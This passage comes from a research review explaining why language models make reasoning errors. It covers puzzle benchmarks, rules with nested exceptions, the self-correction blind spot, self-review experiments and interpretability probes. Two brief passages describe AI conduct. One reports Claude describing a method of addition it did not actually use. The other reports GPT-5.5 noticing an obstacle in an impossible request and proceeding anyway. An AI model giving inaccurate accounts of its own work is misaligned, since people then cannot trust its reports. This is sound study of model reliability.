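The models' failure on lists of seven words reflects what they had learned rather than a hard limit, since a transformer can in theory add a list of numbers in a fixed number of layers. The researchers therefore also tested the models on multiplying a series of 2 × 2 matrices (small grids of numbers). Computer scientists generally believe that a network of fixed depth can't do this for series of every length. Without written steps, the models couldn't multiply even two matrices. But that takes only eight multiplications and four additions, so here too the models failed well below the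 theoretical limit.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known debate about execution concerns a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks this takes at least $2^n-1$ moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles to reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Claude solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks nearly every time. The models' accuracy began to fall sharply at seven or eight disks and dropped to almost zero on larger puzzles. Near that point the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left.

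The researchers then put the algorithm in the prompt, so a model only had to follow it. Accuracy didn't improve, and it still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. The same thing happened with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle in which red and blue checkers swap places. Shojaee and colleagues found this surprising, because following a method should take less work than finding one.

The trial is evidence against the explanation that the model simply lacks a method. It can't distinguish between the execution and separate-mechanisms accounts, because both predict that supplying the method will help little.

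A constant error rate, compounded over many moves, doesn't fit the results well either. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40, which suggests an error rate of roughly 2.5% per move. At that rate, Claude would solve the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, less than half the time, but it almost always succeeded. Claude must therefore have been more likely to make a mistake on each move of the larger puzzle.

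The way models write their solutions may explain this. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, notes that on large puzzles they list the moves without writing out the position after each one. A line that moves disk 1 from one peg to another doesn't record where the other disks are, so the model has to reconstruct their positions from the earlier moves before it writes the next one. With more disks, it has more positions to reconstruct.

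*BeyondBench* (2025) includes an example in which Qwen3-4B, a small model, tried to solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with seven disks. At move 23, it put disk 5 on top of a smaller disk. It continued to move 63, then reported that all the disks had reached the last peg. Seven disks need at least 127 moves and six need 63, so the model may have recalled the wrong stopping point.

Lawsen argues that the collapse comes mainly from the way Shojaee and colleagues designed the test, because a full list of moves may not fit into the model's maximum output. At his estimate of ten tokens per move, 12 disks take about 41,000 tokens and 13 disks about 82,000, while the limit for most models was 64,000. But eight disks take only about 2,550. Lawsen also notes that models sometimes stop well before the limit, and quotes one that did so "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early could explain an incomplete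 list, but not an illegal move near the beginning.

His objection to River Crossing is stronger. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three people, but Shojaee and colleagues had counted these cases as failures. They removed them from their revised paper, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks. They kept their main conclusion because most of the models were already failing at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

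The revised paper also tests whether the errors come from random sampling. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy collapsed at eight disks even at temperature 0, while with ordinary sampling it solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles. Random sampling therefore can't be the main cause of the errors.

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, which takes at least 32,767 moves. They usually wrote a correct one, although he ran too few trials to estimate a reliable success rate. This shows that the models can express the method precisely, which Lawsen takes as evidence that their reasoning is intact. But the program is a standard textbook example, so the retrieval account can explain the result just as well.

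Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated parts of the study with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached. This avoided long outputs, but the model still began to struggle at around eight disks. One bad move at any stage still ruined the attempt. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled from four disks onwards, often making legal moves that only shifted disks back and forth.

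Gemini did much better on solvable River Crossing puzzles. It reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four, which can take up to 200 moves. It had the most difficulty with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three. Besides the number of moves, a puzzle's difficulty can also depend on whether the same pattern keeps repeating and how few sequences of moves work. The compounding formula accounts for this only if the error rate varies from puzzle to puzzle.

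### Exceptions to exceptions

Some rules are hard to apply even though they take only a few steps. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested models on rules with nested exceptions, including a made-up law for spacecraft crews. The law requires applicants to have 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt, except on orbital missions. Anyone with at least 1,000 hours is exempt regardless of age or mission. The leap-year rule also has one exception inside another.

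In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 judged 61 of 68 applicants correctly. The researchers ran the seven cases it got wrong ten more times each, and it got all 70 wrong. One of these applicants was 59 and had 1,000 flight hours but no licence. Claude rejected this person every time, as if the exemption for experienced pilots depended on age.

Claude more likely misread the rule in the same way each time than made independent mistakes. The rule has only a few conditions, so if Claude had been making random mistakes, it should have got some of the 70 attempts right.

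The failure also wasn't shared by all frontier models, and it wasn't permanent. GPT-5.4 got all 68 cases right in March. When Claude Opus 4.6 was tested again in April with the same model name and prompt, it got 67 right, and the newer Claude Opus 4.7 got all 68. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62 to 60.

Warning Claude Opus 4.6 about exceptions lowered its score from 61 to 44. When the prompt told it to evaluate each exemption independently, it wrongly rejected four applicants instead of seven, but it also wrongly accepted 20.

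The answer format may have contributed to the errors because it put the verdict before the reasoning. A model that did no thinking beforehand had to apply the whole chain of exceptions before writing any of it down. On 20 harder insurance cases, GPT-5.4 got 19 right at its default setting, where it did no extended reasoning, and all 20 at a setting that made it reason. A difference of one case could easily be chance, but asking for the reasoning first would be a simple way to test whether the format contributed.

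The samples are small, and the researchers wrote many of the hard cases after seeing where models failed. They work for Aethis, the company developing the rule engine they recommend. But they also report results that weaken their case, and they withdrew an earlier finding about GPT-5.4 when they couldn't reproduce it.

### Is generation or training at fault?

LeCun attributes these failures to errors that build up during generation. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) points out that this explanation assumes training has already produced a model that is accurate at each step, and argues that training to predict the next token can fail to produce such a model.

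One demonstration of this uses a simple map on which several separate paths lead out from a central point. The model receives the connections in jumbled order, along with the centre and the far end of one path, and has to write out the path between them. Only the first step is difficult, because after that each point has just one way forward. To choose the first step correctly, the model has to trace the path back from its far end.

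During training, the model is given the correct path up to each point and learns to predict the next point. For every step after the first, it can do this by looking up which point connects to the current one, without considering the destination. Once it has learned this shortcut, little in the training pushes it to learn the planning that the first step requires. At test time it picks a path more or less at random and follows it correctly to its end, so with five paths it reaches the right destination about one time in five.

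The error comes at the first step and the later steps follow the map, so this isn't compounding. The remedy is also different, since Bachmann and Nagarajan's models solved the task when trained to write the path backwards from the far end, although they still wrote one token at a time. The difficulty therefore lay in what the original training had taught. But the task is artificial and isolates one type of planning, so it doesn't show that the same problem caused GPT-4's errors.

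Reinforcement learning differs from other training in that it can reward a correct final answer however the model reached it. Sinha and colleagues suggest this may be another reason thinking models didn't self-condition. Those models still generate text one token at a time, so their results are also evidence against the idea that generating text this way makes growing errors inevitable.

### What longer reasoning and tools have changed

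Longer chains of thought have helped with some of the puzzles that earlier models failed. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro succeed at block-stacking puzzles, on which Shojaee and colleagues had seen models' accuracy collapse. Gemini 3.0 Pro's performance stayed high when the researchers disguised the tasks, so recall is a less likely explanation. The paper describes the written reasoning as a working memory, where the model tracks what it has to move first. The paper's evidence comes partly from summaries of that reasoning, so it shows only indirectly how the model found the answer.

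Models still complete far fewer steps when they don't write them down. The models that Sinha and colleagues tested in 2025 could do about six additions, and the best models in *Think Fast* in 2026 could follow five or six links. The tasks differ too much to compare directly, but both limits are far below the hundreds or thousands of steps that some models complete with reasoning.

Tools can remove some errors. A calculator gives 1,996,505 every time, and a correct program for the Tower of Hanoi won't misplace a disk. But the model still has to choose what to calculate and enter it correctly. Arkoudas argued in 2023 that splitting a problem into parts and choosing a tool for each already requires reasoning.

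Errors can remain even in the system that Simpson and colleagues recommend, in which a language model turns a law into formal rules and conventional software applies them. In their main test, the researchers gave the software the correct rules and neatly organised facts, and it matched the answer key in all 225 cases. On 949 cases from a public legal benchmark, a language model first had to extract the facts from ordinary text, and the system got 94.8% right, compared with 92.6% for Claude Opus 4.7 on its own. In the leap-year reply, a calculator could have divided 2100 by 400, but only if the model had called it.

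## Whether a model can recognise the error it has just made

The commitment account predicts that a model will reject its own error when the same claim appears elsewhere. Researchers test this by showing the model the erroneous claim again without the original answer.

### Answers first, reasons afterwards

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the account in 2023, wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions for ChatGPT and GPT-4. The questions in the first set asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime, and the correct answer was always yes. Those in the second asked whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college. Those in the third listed twelve one-way flights and asked whether a series of them led from one city to another. The correct answer in both of these sets was always no. To justify a wrong answer, a model must make a specific false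 claim, such as naming a factor of a prime number, and the researchers could then ask about that claim.

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4 and ChatGPT on three sets of yes-or-no questions. Both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, before any working. GPT-4 got 83% of the questions wrong and ChatGPT 60%. In one case GPT-4 wrote that 10,733 is not prime because it is 3 × 3,577, which is 10,731. When the researchers started a new conversation and asked whether 10,733 is divisible by 3, GPT-4 correctly answered no. On average across the three sets, GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims and ChatGPT 67%. The researchers later added LLaMA2-70B-chat, which rejected 94%. They call this kind of error snowballing, because one false statement leads to others that the model wouldn't otherwise make.

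This explanation combines two of the four accounts. A single pass through the model's layers isn't enough to test whether a large number is prime, so the opening "No" is partly a guess, which fits the execution account. The model then invents factors to support that answer, which fits the commitment account.

Asking the models to think step by step cut the error rate to 4% for GPT-4 and 9% for ChatGPT. The commitment account predicts this improvement, but so does the execution account, because written steps give the model more computation. But when Zhang and colleagues put three problems into each question, such as three numbers to test, both models got more than half of the questions wrong even with step-by-step prompting.

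The recognition rates are therefore the better evidence for commitment, but a tendency to say "no" could have inflated them, because "no" was the right answer whenever a follow-up question could expose an error. GPT-4 had also said "no" when asked whether the numbers were prime, so the same tendency could have produced both answers. It can't fully explain the results, since GPT-4 first said "yes" to the flight and senator questions and still rejected its false claims in 94% and 74% of cases, respectively. Including follow-up questions about true claims would have shown how much the tendency mattered.

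The follow-up questions also differed from the original ones in several ways. Each came in a new conversation and asked directly whether a single claim was true. GPT-4 may have rejected the factor because the question focused on it, rather than because the earlier answer was no longer in the conversation.

### The same error in two places

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) changes only where an error appears. In one condition, he puts a wrong answer in the model's own turn, as if the model had written it, and lets the model continue. In the other, he puts the same wrong answer in the user's message and the model replies. If the model corrects the error only in the user's message, lack of knowledge can't explain why it fails to correct the same error in its own turn.

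Let $A_{\text{user}}$ be the share of cases in which the model reaches the right final answer when the error is in the user's message, and $A_{\text{own}}$ the share when the error is in its own turn. The self-correction blind spot is

$$B=1-\frac{A_{\text{own}}}{A_{\text{user}}}$$

For example, suppose a model corrects 80% of errors in the user's message and 28.4% of the same errors in its own turn. Its blind spot is $1-0.284/0.8=0.645$, which means its correction rate is 64.5% lower for errors in its own turn. The share of errors it leaves uncorrected there is a different figure, 71.6%.

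Tsui tested 14 non-reasoning models with openly available weights, including Qwen3 models with thinking turned off. Their average blind spot was 64.5%. He used three sets of errors. The first contained wrong answers to trivial questions, such as "The answer is 3" for 1 + 1. For the second, GPT-4.1 inserted a mistake into solutions to GSM8K school problems. The third contained real mistakes that language models had made on harder mathematics. The table shows how often, on average, the models reached the right answer, including when Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error.

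| Errors | In the user's message | In the model's own turn | Own turn, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91% | 50% | 96% |
| School problems | 88% | 18% | 80% |
| Harder mathematics | 62% | 20% | 50% |

Individual models varied widely around these averages. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 98% of the errors in its own turn, while Qwen3-14B corrected almost none. Claude Sonnet 4, which is neither small nor open, still had an average blind spot of 41.4%. It did worst on the most obvious errors, the trivial ones, correcting 99.7% of them in the user's message but only 43% in its own turn.

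One reason may be that "The answer is 3" already looks like a finished reply. In the example Tsui prints, the model ends its turn there. It neither defends the error, as GPT-4 did when it invented factors, nor writes anything that could correct it. When a user states the wrong answer instead, the model has to write a new turn. Tsui acknowledges that his design can't separate the effect of who wrote the error from the effect of starting a new turn. The blind spot is therefore good evidence that models fail to use knowledge they have, but weaker evidence that they fail because they are staying consistent with what they have already written.

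### Why "Wait" helps

Adding "Wait" reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, to about 7%. The models needed no further training, so they already had the ability to correct the errors.

The word "Wait", however, both stops the model from ending its turn and suggests that something is wrong, since in ordinary text it often comes before a correction. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. Every answer in the benchmark contained an error, so a model could only gain by reconsidering. In normal use most of a good model's answers are right, and the results don't show how often "Wait" would lead it to abandon a correct answer.

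Tsui traces the blind spot to post-training. He counted words that often signal a correction, such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Hold on", in several datasets used for supervised fine-tuning. The typical example contained none in the five ordinary datasets. In two datasets written by reasoning models, it contained 30 in one and 170 in the other. Some of that difference must come from length, since reasoning models write much longer texts and the count includes common words such as "But". Still, fine-tuning on few examples of an assistant correcting itself probably does little to make a model more likely to produce corrections.

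A training experiment gives stronger evidence. Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, and its blind spot fell by 76.0%. On school problems, the model corrected 1.9% of the errors in its own turn before the training and 36.3% afterwards. More than 98% of the examples weren't about mathematics, so the model is unlikely to have learned the answers from them. However, the blind spot compares this rate, as a ratio, with the model's success at correcting errors in the user's message, and part of the fall came from a drop in that success, from 65.2% to 55.6% on the same problems. The examples also taught the model to reason at more length in general, which may account for some of the gain.

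Tsui also recorded the internal states of two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, at the last token of an error, once with the error in the model's turn and once with it in the user's message. The average difference between the two states gives a direction that encodes whose turn it is. He then left the error in the model's own turn and shifted the internal state along this direction, towards the state for a user's message.

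A moderate push in this direction raised Llama's success on the school problems from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a push of the same size in a random direction left it at 1.9%. Qwen's success rose from 19.0% to 31.4%. So the way a model represents whose turn it is affects whether it corrects an error. But both models remained well short of the 65.2% and 89.5% they respectively achieved when the error was in the user's message, and Qwen showed no clear benefit on the trivial questions. "Wait" barely moved either model in this direction, so it must work mostly in some other way. The commitment account may therefore need more than one mechanism to explain why a model sticks to its error.

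### A mathematical theory of the blind spot

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, claim to explain the blind spot mathematically. Their idea is that an error disturbs the model's internal state, and that the disturbance either fades or grows as the model writes on. If $J_t$ describes how a small change in the state at one step affects the state at the next, the effect over $T$ steps is the product

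$$F_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}J_t$$

The spectral radius $\rho$ of this product is the size of its largest eigenvalue. Roughly, a disturbance keeps growing if $\rho$ is above 1 and dies out if $\rho$ is below 1. Petrova and Vejsiu claim that a model has a blind spot exactly when $\rho\ge 1$. They also claim that a word such as "Wait" triggers a correction when its relative effect on the internal state, a number between 0 and 1, exceeds

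$$\kappa^*=\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

The two claims are inconsistent. When $\rho$ is above 1, $\kappa^*$ is negative, so any word would pass the threshold. Petrova and Vejsiu concede that the threshold is vacuous there and say that reinforcement learning must first lower $\rho$. But in Tsui's experiment, "Wait" worked on models that had received no such training. To reproduce his result, Petrova and Vejsiu set $\rho$ to 0.95, a value at which their theory predicts no blind spot.

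The proof also treats an error in the user's message as text, but an error in the model's own turn as a disturbance of its internal state. A language model reads both as tokens, and in Tsui's test the model hadn't generated the errors in its own turn.

The reported measurements raise further doubts. The paper gives an average starting blind spot of 64.5% across its four text models, which is exactly Tsui's average for 14 models. But its figures for the four models are 64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%, which average about 36%. Until someone resolves these problems, the theory adds little to the case for commitment.

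### Errors that models make themselves

The 64.5% figure comes from errors that Tsui placed in the models' answers. He also collected wrong answers that three small models (7 or 8 billion parameters each) had written themselves and left uncorrected. The blind-spot formula is no use here because the models corrected none of these errors in their own turn, so Tsui put each wrong answer in a user's message and checked whether the model that had written it now reached the right one.

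The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of their errors. Both ends of the range come from Llama 3.1 8B, which corrected about 6 of its 138 mathematical errors in one collection and 14 of its 130 factual errors. Leaving out the hardest competition problems from another collection raised the figures to between 10.5% and 12.5%.

The low figures are consistent with the 64.5% because the two tests use different kinds of error. Planted errors fall mostly on problems that the model can solve, unlike its natural errors. Suppose a model knows how to solve 900 problems out of 1,000. It slips on 10 of those 900 and gets the other 100 wrong because it can't solve them, so it makes 110 errors. If it can correct every slip but nothing else, it will correct 10 of the 110, or about 9%, when a user shows them to it. Now suppose a researcher plants an error in the answer to each of the 1,000 problems. The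 same model will correct 90% of these errors when they appear in a user's message.

Commitment alone therefore does not explain most of these natural errors. If a model still gets the answer wrong when the mistake is presented as someone else's, there is no sign that it had the right answer and was only staying consistent with its own text. It may have lacked the knowledge or the method, or it may have made the same slip twice.

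Tsui reasonably calls his range a lower bound, since he counted a case as a success only if the model reached the right final answer. A model that spotted the error but couldn't finish the problem got no credit. But the range may also overstate the role of commitment, because some of the successes may just be second attempts that came out right. One could check by asking the model the original question again in slightly different words, without showing it the wrong answer.

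The contrast with Zhang and colleagues' 87% for GPT-4 has several likely causes. They chose questions that are hard to answer in one word but whose supporting claims are easy to check. They picked out the false claim and asked about it directly, so GPT-4 didn't have to find the error or solve the whole problem. GPT-4 was also a much stronger model than the three in Tsui's test. The right answer to Zhang and colleagues' follow-up question was always "no", so guessing could also have raised the score.

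Neither figure is a general estimate of how many errors come from commitment. The leap-year reply is more like Zhang and colleagues' cases, because it already states the rule and checking the answer takes one division, while a mistake in the middle of a difficult proof is more like Tsui's natural errors.

### Asking a model to check its answer

If models could usually recognise their own errors, asking them to review their answers should improve those answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), using GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2. Each model answered a question, then went through up to two rounds of reviewing its answer and answering again, without outside information about whether it had been right.

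Accuracy usually fell when models reviewed their own answers. On 200 GSM8K problems, GPT-4 went from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. Llama 2 went from 62.0% to 36.5%. On a set of common-sense questions, GPT-3.5 dropped from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review.

Earlier studies had reported gains from the same kind of review, but they used the answer key to stop the process as soon as the model was right. When Huang and colleagues did this, GPT-4's score on GSM8K rose to 97.5%. Stopping there prevents the model from replacing a right answer with a wrong one, but it doesn't make the model better at finding mistakes. On multiple-choice questions, continuing the review also reveals that the last choice was wrong, which leaves fewer options to guess from.

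GPT-3.5 kept its answer to about three quarters of the GSM8K problems, but when it changed one, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than to correct a mistake. On the commitment account, we would expect models to keep their answers, so that account doesn't explain why GPT-3.5 gave up right ones. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models couldn't properly judge whether their reasoning was correct.

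Some of the drop in accuracy came from the wording of the prompt. One prompt told the model to report any serious problems it found, which suggests that there may be some. When the researchers instead asked GPT-4-Turbo to verify whether its answer was correct and explain, its GSM8K score still fell, but by only half a percentage point.

These results and the blind spot point to different problems. The models in Tsui's test needed prompting to reconsider answers that were all wrong. Huang and colleagues prompted models to reconsider answers that were mostly right, and the models often couldn't tell which ones to change. Useful self-correction requires a model both to be ready to reconsider its answers and to judge which ones to change.

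### Passing the answer to another model

Models correct errors better in someone else's message than in their own. Tsui therefore suggests that systems with several models might partly avoid the blind spot, since one model's answer would reach the next as outside text.

Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 answer GSM8K problems, read one another's answers and revise their own. After two rounds, or nine answers in total, accuracy was 83.0%, up from 76.7% for a single answer. But taking the most common of nine separate answers gave 88.2%, so the copies didn't seem to gain more from criticising one another than they would have from voting.

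Errors can also become harder to detect as they pass between models. *The Hallucination Snowball* studied four models working in sequence on financial analysis, with 346 false statements planted at the first stage. Later stages turned the false figures into calculations and then into prose, and this change in form hid the errors regardless of who wrote them. GPT-4o detected 72.0% of the errors at the first stage but only 50.9% at the last.

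### How reasoning models correct themselves

The reasoning models that Tsui tested, including DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, had much smaller blind spots. Some were slightly negative, which means that the model did better when the error was in its own turn. QwQ-32B most often continued from an error with "Wait".

The clearest comparison is between Qwen3-14B with thinking turned off and with it turned on. Averaged over the three sets, the model reached the right answer after 11.7% of the errors in its own turn with thinking off and 84.3% with thinking on. Adding "Wait" with thinking off raised the rate to 86.8%. The weights were the same throughout, so missing knowledge can't explain the difference, which comes from whether the model re-examines what it has written.

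A model can have a small blind spot and still leave many of its errors uncorrected. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, had a blind spot of only 0.5% on the harder mathematics problems. It reached the right answer 49.1% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 48.9% when the error was in its own turn, so it failed to correct about half of the errors in either case.

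The errors were also planted, so they may be easier to notice than mistakes a reasoning model makes itself. A model's own mistake may come from a misunderstanding that also affects every later check.

Tsui's test used reasoning models from 2025 or earlier, so it doesn't show how often the newest ones correct themselves. GPT-5.5's answers to Wu, Xue and colleagues' impossible requests suggest that a newer model can still notice a problem and fail to act on it. The model sometimes pointed out the obstacle and carried out the request anyway. An instruction to wait and look again may not help in such cases, because the model has already found the problem.

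## What measurements inside the model show

Researchers with access to a model's internals can record the calculations that produced a wrong sentence, which can't be identified from a transcript. They can also change those calculations and see what the model writes instead. Their results are most directly relevant to the separate-mechanisms account, which predicts that explaining a task and doing it will involve different components.

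### Reading, changing and tracing internal activity

A transformer's internal activity consists of the long list of numbers that each layer produces at each token. Let $h$ be the list for one layer and one token.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from $h$. To build a probe for wrong answers, researchers collect many answers, mark them, and fit a weight for each number in the list:

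$$P(\text{the answer is right})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Here $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ is a constant. If the probe also works on new answers, then $h$ carries information about whether an answer is right, but the model may not use it. Similarly, a mechanic can sometimes hear that an engine is about to fail, though the noise has no effect on the engine.

In an intervention, researchers change $h$ while the model is running, for example by adding a multiple of some direction $v$, and compare the output with the original. If the output changes as expected, that part of the activity affects it. Tsui used this method when he shifted a model's activity towards the state for a user's message. A large change can put a model into a state it would never reach by itself, so the result doesn't always show how the model normally behaves.

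Researchers use circuit tracing to look for the steps that lead from the prompt to the answer. A circuit is a set of internal components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Circuits are hard to find because a single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things. To get around this, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, trained a second network to imitate part of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model from October 2024. The second network has 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or a number ending in 9. For each prompt, the researchers calculated how much each feature contributed to later features and to the next token, then dropped the weak links. The resulting map of the computation is called an attribution graph. Because it describes an imitation of Claude, they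 checked it by suppressing or swapping features in Claude itself.

For instance, Claude correctly completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The map showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which helped produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento". So Claude did use the intermediate step of identifying Texas, although a shortcut from Dallas to Austin was also active.

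Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published come from that quarter. Their method also takes the model's attention (which earlier tokens it draws information from) as given. That is a serious gap for the leap-year reply, where the most interesting question is why the clause about 400 had so little influence on the next sentence. The answer may well lie in the attention.

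### How Claude adds 36 and 59

When asked for 36 + 59 in one word, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95. Tracing showed that it uses two paths at once. One estimates the size of the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60, and gets a total near 92. The other uses only the last digits to work out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95.

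The two paths together give the right sum whenever the estimate is off by less than 5, because numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart. A worse estimate, such as 88, would lead to 85. A pupil who forgot to carry the one would also write 85, so a reader couldn't tell from the wrong answer alone which method had failed.

Claude uses the last-digit path for more than this particular sum. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active when Claude predicted the publication year of a journal volume, which it can work out by adding the volume number to the year before the journal began. Replacing this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

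The researchers then asked Claude how it had got 95. Claude replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. But when the researchers traced the answer 95 in this longer conversation, they found the same two paths as before. Claude had correctly described the school method without using it. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that this is because the model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while its ability to add comes from whatever internal changes made it better at predicting sums.

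The researchers compared the model's explanation with a measurement of its computation, and the two didn't match. This is more direct evidence than the potemkin results, which come from comparing one piece of a model's text with another.

In this case, though, Claude got the sum right and described a valid method. The example shows that a model can explain one method and use another without making an error, but it doesn't show that errors in general come from such a mismatch. The order also differs from the leap-year reply. Claude wrote 95 before it explained anything, so the explanation could not have guided the sum, whereas the leap-year rule was already in the model's input when the model broke it. The reported tracing starts from the number 95, not from the sentence about carrying, so it doesn't identify the components that produced the explanation.

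No published study appears to have traced a case in which a model writes a rule but then answers wrongly because the components that could apply the rule have too little influence. Researchers would need to trace such a case to attribute the leap-year reply to separate mechanisms.

In a much smaller model, researchers have traced an arithmetic error to its cause. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, studied a one-layer transformer trained only to add. It works on all the columns of a sum in parallel, using different methods for different columns. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) gives 77,778 + 22,222 as an example of the rare sums the model gets wrong. The carried 1 has to pass through four columns, which is difficult when the model works on them all at once. This supports the execution account for that model,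 but the model can't explain addition, so it can't show a gap between explaining and doing.

### Signs of an error that the answer doesn't show

A model's internal activity may contain information that its answer doesn't reflect, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that the information was missing. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tested for such information in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained probes to predict whether an answer was correct, using the model's activity at the words that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut.

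They compared the probes with two simpler signs of confidence: the probability the model gave to the tokens of its answer, and how strongly it favoured "true" when asked whether the answer was correct. The table shows how often each method ranked a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. It gives the result for the best version of each method in the paper's main comparison.

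| Model and task | Token probabilities | Asking the model | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, trivia | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B, pronouns | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B, trivia | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3 8B, pronouns | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3 8B, mathematics | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.95 |

Orgad and colleagues tested whether the probes could do more than detect hard questions, which models tend to get wrong. They had a model answer each question 30 times and used the probe to choose one of the answers. Detecting difficulty wouldn't help with that choice, because all 30 answers are to the same question. Choosing by probe still raised accuracy on all three tasks. On trivia, the gain was small where the model was usually right, but it reached 30 to 40 percentage points in some of the groups where the model was usually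 wrong or gave inconsistent answers.

This result counts against a simple version of the retrieval account, in which a model that gives a wrong answer contains no better information. But saying that the model knew the right answer would overstate the result. The probe learned from thousands of marked answers how to use the model's internal activity to judge whether an answer is correct, and the model may have no component that does the same. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* presents the probe as a diagnostic tool, not as a way to fix errors.

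A probe trained on one task also rarely detected errors on another better than the token probabilities alone did, unless the two tasks needed similar skills. So these models don't seem to have one general signal for "this is wrong" that they could use after any mistake. For example, a probe trained on trivia errors might miss an answer that breaks the leap-year rule.

Other researchers disagree about what the mismatch between probes and answers means. *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) notes that earlier probes were only slightly more reliable than asking the model. It attributes many of the mismatches to the probe and the model's output using the same internal activity in different ways, which doesn't require the model to intend to write something it "knows" to be false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) argues for sorting statements into three categories instead of only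 true and false. A model that has no information about a statement is probably in a different state from one that represents it as false, but a probe with two categories can't distinguish them.

### What a model can put into words

Probes show that some information doesn't reach the answer. A later study asks what distinguishes the information that a model can report. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activity at one token affects the final layer at that token and at later ones, and averaged this over a thousand prompts:

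$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

Here $\ell$ is the layer, $t$ is the token where the change is made and $t'$ is the token where its effect appears. Combining $J_\ell$ with the weights that turn the final layer into words gives a direction in the activity for every token in the vocabulary. Activity along the direction for "soccer" makes the model more likely to write "soccer", now or later. The researchers use the name J-space for the part of the activity that a small number of these directions can describe.

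In one experiment, researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. The direction for "soccer" was strongly active just before Claude answered. When they swapped it for the direction for "rugby", Claude named rugby. This isn't very surprising, because they had defined each direction by its effect on words.

In a further test, the researchers recorded Claude's activity for many concepts and split each record into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The J-space part made up only 6% to 7% of the variation in the record. Yet when they swapped one concept for another using only that part, the new concept appeared among Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. When they swapped the rest instead, adjusted to the same strength, it appeared in only 5%. Most of what the model represented about a concept therefore had little effect on what it could report.

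The model can also use information that it isn't ready to report. In another test, Claude had to predict the next word of a passage written in the past tense. It chose a suitable word, but "past" never appeared among the strongest J-space readings. When the researchers asked when the events took place, "past" did appear while Claude was reading the same passage. So being ready to name a pattern is a different internal state from following it, even in a model that can do both.

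Here the model does something correctly without naming it, whereas the leap-year reply states a rule and then fails to follow it. The paper also offers a possible explanation for the leap-year error. With the J-space suppressed, the model still wrote fluently and made many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. So a model might recite a familiar rule fluently while the exception about 400 never becomes available for reasoning. That would be a version of the retrieval account. It is speculative for now, but researchers could test it by checking whether words such as "exception" appear in the J-space as the model writes "so".

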